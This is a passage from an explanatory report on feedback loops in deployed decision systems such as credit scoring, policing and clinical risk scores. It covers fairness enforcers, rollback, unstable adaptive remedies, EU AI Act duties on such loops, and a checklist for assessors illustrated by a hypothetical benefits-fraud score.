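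Re-ranking changes what people see without changing the model. In the simulation of restaurants in Boston, moving less popular venues up the list cut the number of venues with no visits by more than half and reduced accuracy modestly.

Human review weakens a loop only if the reviewers have information from outside it. A doctor who examines a patient can learn about pain that no prescription database records. A crime analyst who reads the same arrest records as the software will probably choose many of the same streets. Review also takes time, about 67 hours a week for 400 refusals at ten minutes each. The team should count how often reviewers overrule the system, because if they almost never do, the review is changing very little.

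A team can also limit how others use its model's predictions. The developers of the search-query model that influenced advertising prices could have required other teams to ask before using its predictions. This might prevent a hidden loop, but it could also deny another team a useful tool.

Limits on how staff use a score are harder to enforce. A pharmacy chain could require pharmacists to write down a reason other than the NarxCare score whenever they refuse to fill a prescription. This would make them look at the patient's situation, unless they started copying the same reason into every form.

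### Enforcing a limit while the system runs

An enforcer, also called a shield, is a program that overrides some decisions to keep an outcome within set limits. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) built enforcers for requirements such as "after 100 applicants, the approval rates of two groups must differ by at most 10 percentage points". The enforcer receives each applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the penalty for overriding it.

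It plans backwards from the end. A final tally of approvals that meets the limit has a cost of zero, and one that breaks it has an infinite cost. The expected cost v of every earlier tally is then

v = Σ θ(x) × min{v if it follows the recommendation, c + v if it overrides it}

The sum is over each kind of applicant x who might come next, θ(x) is the probability of that kind, and c is the penalty for overriding. The enforcer overrides a recommendation only when doing so gives the lower penalty overall. The calculation needs only the number of applicants and approvals in each group, not their order, and took about a second for 100 applicants.

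In tests on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, models without one of these enforcers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. With an enforcer, they never broke it at the end of the period. This guarantee holds even if the estimate of θ is wrong, since the error affects only the cost.

When the gap between groups was limited to 10 percentage points, enforcing demographic parity usually reduced accuracy by less than 4 points, but enforcing equal opportunity on German Credit reduced it by more than 50. The enforcer also corrects differences that arise by chance. If a lender approves applicants from two groups of 50 at the same underlying rate of 50%, chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 points about three times in ten. If a team sets a strict limit over a short period, the enforcer will therefore override many decisions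 that had nothing to do with bias.

#### Why a long average changes slowly

Cano and colleagues prove in their survey of monitors and enforcers that one decision can move an average over t decisions by at most 1/t. A lender that has approved 60% of 10,000 applicants would have to reject the next 2,000 to bring its overall approval rate down to 50%. If it instead approved half of new applicants, the overall rate would take 90,000 more decisions to fall to 51%.

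A long average can also hide a new problem. Suppose two groups had equal approval rates for their first 10,000 applicants each, and then a gap of 20 points appears. The average gap reaches 5 points only after another 3,333 applicants per group. Limiting the gap for each quarter or year avoids this, but chance affects the measured gap more over shorter periods.

*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a gentler enforcer that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the average moves away from a target. If the target is 50% and μ is the average so far, this probability might be 4(μ − 0.5)². The enforcer would then overturn 4% of approvals when the average is 60% and 16% when it is 70%.

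The researchers prove that the average settles if the model's own approval rate stays fixed. If the model approves 65% of applicants and the team tunes the enforcer to reach 50%, the enforcer has to override 15% of all decisions indefinitely. It corrects the outcome but not the cause, so the team should monitor the number of overrides. A steady rise may mean the underlying loop is getting stronger.

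If the model's approval rate changes unpredictably, for example because of retraining, the enforcer can only keep the long-run average within a range. The formula above guarantees an average between 25% and 75%. A much steeper function that the researchers also used would narrow the range to about 43–57%, but it overrides more decisions.

They compared the new enforcer with two of the earlier ones on sequences of 500 people from three datasets. The allowed gap was 15 points, and the new enforcer also had a long-term target of at most 7.5 points.

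| Enforcer | Average final gap | Average number of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| New, gradual | 2.6 points | 25 |
| Same plan reused in every period | 3.6 points | 24 |
| New plan for each period | 7.2 points | 6 |

None of these tests included feedback. *Fairness Shields* assumes that the mix of applicants stays the same and leaves for future work the case in which decisions change it. An enforcer can therefore keep two groups' approval rates equal while defaults lower one group's credit scores. To prevent that, the team would have to put a limit on the scores, which the enforcer can influence only indirectly and after a delay.

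### Stopping and rolling back

A team should stop a system if the harm would pass its limit before a repair could take effect. Suppose the gap between two groups' approval rates is 3 points and grows by half a point a month, and the limit is 5 points. If the repair takes two months, the gap reaches 4 points, so the system can keep running. If it takes six months, the gap reaches 6 points, so the team should stop the system now. When the possible harm is death or the loss of a home, the team should act on weaker evidence, because waiting for certainty could do more harm than an unnecessary pause.

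Switching off a model can also do harm. If the hospital switches off its readmission model without a replacement, the follow-up care stops too, and 150 more patients return each year. The team should therefore prepare a replacement procedure in advance and decide who can order the switch.

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version of the software, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This undoes a change within days, but the data collected since the change remain. If a lender restores last year's model and then retrains it on records from the faulty period, the same distortion can return. The lender should mark or remove those records and keep a copy of the data from before the problem began.

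The people affected don't return to their earlier state either. A rejected applicant whose credit score fell after several further applications may still be below the old model's cut-off. Extra prescribers affect a patient's Narx Scores for up to two years. A police department that drops its software but still plans patrols from the same arrest records may keep sending officers to the same streets.

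Even reversible harm can fade slowly. Suppose the number of undertreated patients in the earlier example has reached 2,500, and the share who find adequate care each month then returns from 4% to 5%. The number falls back towards 2,000, but about 2,270 patients are still undertreated a year later. A repair should therefore also help people who have already been harmed, for instance by offering rejected applicants a new assessment. That requires a record of who they are, and it can't help anyone who has died.

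### Adaptive remedies and new loops

A remedy that adjusts itself to the latest outcomes is another feedback loop, and delay can make it unstable. Suppose a lender changes its cut-offs every quarter to remove the gap between two groups' approval rates, but its figures are one quarter old. If g is the gap and the lender corrects a share k of the reported gap, then

gₜ₊₁ = gₜ − k × gₜ₋₁

With k = 1 and a starting gap of 6 points, the gap becomes 6, 0, −6, −6, 0 and 6 points, then repeats, so the advantage keeps passing from one group to the other. With k = 0.5, the gap shrinks to almost nothing after a few smaller swings. If the figures are two years old, as they could be for loan repayment, the correction settles only if k is below about 0.18. The lender therefore has to correct slowly, and the original loop may grow in the meantime.

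Researchers need methods for choosing a correction that is fast enough to stop the original loop but too weak to start a new one, even when the team doesn't know the exact gain or delay. Cano and colleagues see combining monitors and enforcers as a way to handle unknown changes in the environment, but they leave it to future work. Such a combination would have to account for how the enforcer affects the monitor's data and what happens when the model trains on decisions that the enforcer has changed.

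Simulated lenders would be a good place to start. Researchers could give each one a retrained model, repayments that arrive two years late, an enforcer and a small amount of random lending, and vary how strongly people react. They could then compare the adaptive remedy with a plain one, such as a fixed cut-off and yearly retraining, over ten simulated years. The comparison should include the simulations in which two remedies conflict, such as when the enforcer overrides the random approvals the lender needs for its data.

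## What the law asks for and how to judge whether the work was done

Most of the work described so far is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to requiring it, because one of its provisions explicitly mentions feedback loops.

### What Article 15(4) covers

The Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for credit scoring, hiring, policing and public benefits, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to some of these systems. It requires their providers, the organisations that develop them or have them developed, to prevent, or at least minimise, the danger of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Providers must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

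This wording is broader than that of an earlier draft, quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which referred to "outputs used as an input". Read strictly, the draft would not have covered the patrol loop, because arrest records are not outputs of a patrol model. The final text covers it because the model's predictions influence those records.

However, the sentence applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release. It does not cover a lender's frozen model, even if rejections lead to credit checks that lower applicants' scores. Frozen models are common in regulated products. Participants in *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024) described how developers freeze a model before a regulator approves the product. It is less clear whether a model that its provider retrains once a year "continues to learn". *Update Opacity* (2026) counts planned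 periodic retraining as continued learning.

The word "biased" may narrow the sentence further. The hospital model that starts and stops follow-up care every other year is badly wrong, but it may be equally wrong for every group. If "biased" means unfair between groups, the sentence does not cover that loop.

Other parts of Article 15 apply to frozen models too. High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Nolte, Rateike and Finck note in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that feedback loops are one cause of the data shifts that robustness research studies. They also point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". A lender could therefore argue that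 its model performs consistently because its accuracy is stable, even if one group's credit scores keep falling.

### What the other duties add

Article 9 requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, whether or not the model keeps learning after release. This requirement is probably the strongest legal basis for mapping loops before release. A lender would find it hard to call the credit-check loop unforeseeable when researchers have already described it.

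The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. A team that keeps only six months of logs can't reconstruct what happened in a feedback loop that takes two years to complete a cycle.

Providers must also monitor their systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this should include interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Such monitoring could catch cases like the two hospital models that make each other's predictions out of date. But it does not cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. The provider of a patrol program may therefore never see the records that would reveal its loop, and the police would have to look for it themselves.

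The duty to report serious incidents is less useful here. As the law firm CMS summarises it, providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A gap that grows by half a point each quarter has no obvious incident date, and the causal link may take years to establish.

A newer provision, Article 4a, makes it easier to compare groups by permitting organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This wording also covers systems that do not keep learning, but for deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, the processing is allowed rather than required. Organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever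 comes first. Deleting it makes it harder to notice if the bias returns, although a team could keep anonymous yearly totals for each group.

### Retraining under an approved plan

A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so that assessment can cover a series of retrained models.

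The plan's acceptance rule is therefore very important. The plan should compare each version with fixed records from before release, to avoid the moving-baseline problem, and state when retraining must stop. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests related questions for hiring systems, such as whether self-learning is off by default, what happens when drift triggers an alarm, and whether tests show that the original assessment still holds.

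US medical-device law has a similar arrangement. A manufacturer can submit to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares the two approaches and argues that the accuracy declared for a retrained system should describe the training recipe, since the accuracy of one trained model doesn't establish the accuracy of the next. It proposes adding an upper limit on the probability that a retrained model falls below a declared standard. This improves on testing a single model, but a recipe that works on today's data could still fail on data changed by its models' predictions. To cover feedback loops, the provider would also have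 to test the recipe over several simulated rounds.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet, so no authority has been able to enforce Article 15(4). They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
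| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amended text leaves open whether retraining is a significant change in design. If it isn't, a bank could start using a credit model in November 2027, retrain it every month, and never have to meet the requirements.

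The Omnibus gives the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called for more openness about this work. Outsiders have reason to follow it because the standard on robustness could determine whether a provider has to look for loops around a frozen model.

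Guidance on monitoring is also late. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template instead, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

### Platforms and outside researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act has broader requirements, but only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including the risks that recommendation algorithms pose to public debate and mental health. They must also reduce these risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. These requirements apply whether or not a model keeps learning.

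The same law lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from these platforms to study systemic risks. To study a feedback loop, they would need past model versions, recommendations and dated outcomes covering several years, which a platform can supply only if it has kept them.

Researchers have no comparable right under the AI Act to study a bank's or a hospital's system. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the regulator, but they would need technical staff to use it. Article 4a also forbids organisations from sharing the sensitive data processed under it with other parties. An organisation could instead run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and release only the totals.

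In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a non-binding review of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They found no trusted guidelines for monitoring methods, and they list baselines, drift and the cost of long-term tracking among the unsolved problems. They also report too little research on feedback loops between people and AI, although much of their discussion of this concerns how to collect users' comments. The review focuses mainly on generative AI, so it covers systems such as credit scores in less detail.

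### Should the duties be binding?

The best argument for binding duties is that the people the software harms are often not the ones who pay for it. A bank notices quickly if its model loses money, but it may never learn that the applicants it rejected were worse off two years later. Experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted said that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers may not pay for monitoring. Competition alone is therefore unlikely to produce the necessary records. Nolte and colleagues cite the Commission's reasoning that careful companies would make sure their products work anyway, and that the law is needed for the others.

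One argument against binding duties is that monitoring takes staff, computing power and years of storage, which a small company can afford less easily than a large one. The European Union itself concluded that the missing standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Binding rules can also slow the research they depend on. One workshop participant told NIST that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one that is exempt from the usual review of research on people.

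A more serious objection is that the methods are too weak to support a strict duty. None of the three randomised tests for feedback has yet found a previously unknown loop in a live system. If the law required teams to prove that no harmful loop exists, none could honestly do so.

Weak methods also make it easy to produce the paperwork without detecting anything. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which describes a self-updating AI system for credit decisions, lists the evidence an examiner would receive for each duty in the AI Act. For feedback loops, the evidence is a set of tests on held-out cases, which can't show how applicants react to decisions. The paper calls its test weak and says it has no evidence on bias, because its test data don't include protected characteristics such as ethnicity.

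Assessors' checklists can have the same gap. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, requires a process for retraining when new data arrive, for example because of drift, and suggests ADWIN as a drift detector. ADWIN can't identify feedback, so the hospital whose yearly retraining keeps stopping its follow-up care could have such a process, use ADWIN, and still have the loop.

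The law could also encourage providers to freeze their models to avoid Article 15(4), which would leave in place any loops that run through the models' inputs.

These objections count against requiring a particular detection method, but much less against requiring a loop map, a stated limit and long-lasting records. These three take comparatively little work, and nobody can recreate missing records later. The best policy for now is probably to require all three for every high-risk system, whether or not it is frozen, and to require randomised tests only where they are ethical and large enough to be informative.

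### Six questions for an assessor

An assessor can be a regulator, an auditor, a customer or a colleague from another team. For most listed uses other than biometrics, the AI Act lets providers assess their own systems, so an outside review may happen only if someone asks for it.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign that the work was not done |
|---|---|---|
| How can a decision return to the system? | A dated map that includes people's reactions, checked with staff and those affected | The diagram ends at the prediction or shows only retraining |
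| What must not happen, to whom and for how long? | A limit and a period, with reasons, written before release | The only goal is to be "fair and accurate" |
| How might the outcome develop? | Simulations of the whole period with a range of plausible reactions | One curve based on one set of guesses |
| Do decisions change later data or outcomes? | A randomised or staggered test, with the smallest effect it could reliably detect | "No significant effect", with no sample size |
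| What has changed since release? | A monitor that compares outcomes with fixed records from before release | The baseline moves with each retraining |
| Who can stop the system? | A named person, a limit for stopping and a rehearsed replacement procedure | The provider and the user each name the other |

A reviewer can also pick one link on the map and look for it in the simulation, the test and the monitor. If the team wrote each document separately to satisfy a checklist, the link will probably be missing from some of them. A missing test can be acceptable, since randomising may be unethical, but the team should be able to show what it did instead.

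### A hypothetical benefits-fraud score

Suppose a city starts using a fraud score for housing benefit in March 2027. Each year the score flags 2,200 households, and the city suspends their payments while it investigates. The vendor retrains the model every year on the results. The file looks good because accuracy on held-out cases has risen each year, a drift detector runs daily, and every new version has passed its regression test.

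The vendor's loop map shows only the retraining loop. A caseworker tells the assessor that some households fall behind on their rent during the suspension. Rent arrears are one of the model's inputs, so this second loop would continue even if the vendor stopped retraining the model.

The city has no long-term requirement. It could decide, for example, that in every year until 2031 it will suspend payments to no more than 1% of the households entitled to them, and that these suspension rates for households with regular and irregular incomes will differ by at most half a percentage point.

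The vendor's simulation assumes that a suspension raises the share of households in arrears from 20% to 21%, but the vendor gives no source or range for this increase. The city ran a test in which it randomly chose 100 flagged households to investigate at once and another 100 to investigate a year later. It found no significant difference in arrears. But if suspensions raise the share from 20% to 25%, a test of this size has only about a one in seven chance of detecting the increase. For an 80% chance, the city would need about 1,100 households in each group, and the two groups together would include everyone it flags in a year. Any wrongful payments to half of those households would then continue for another year.

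The monitor compares each month with the month before, and the city deletes its logs after six months. The city's accounts still show when it suspended each payment, so the assessor can reconstruct part of the history but can't recover the scores. The contract makes the vendor responsible for monitoring, although only the city can see the arrears. Nobody at either organisation has clear authority to stop the system.

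Because the city is a public authority and started using the score before December 2027, it may have until August 2030 to meet the high-risk requirements. But it could stop deleting the logs today, name someone who can switch off the score, and keep paying households while it investigates them. Continuing the payments would break the loop that runs through rent arrears without switching off the score, though some payments would be wrongful and the city would have to recover them later.
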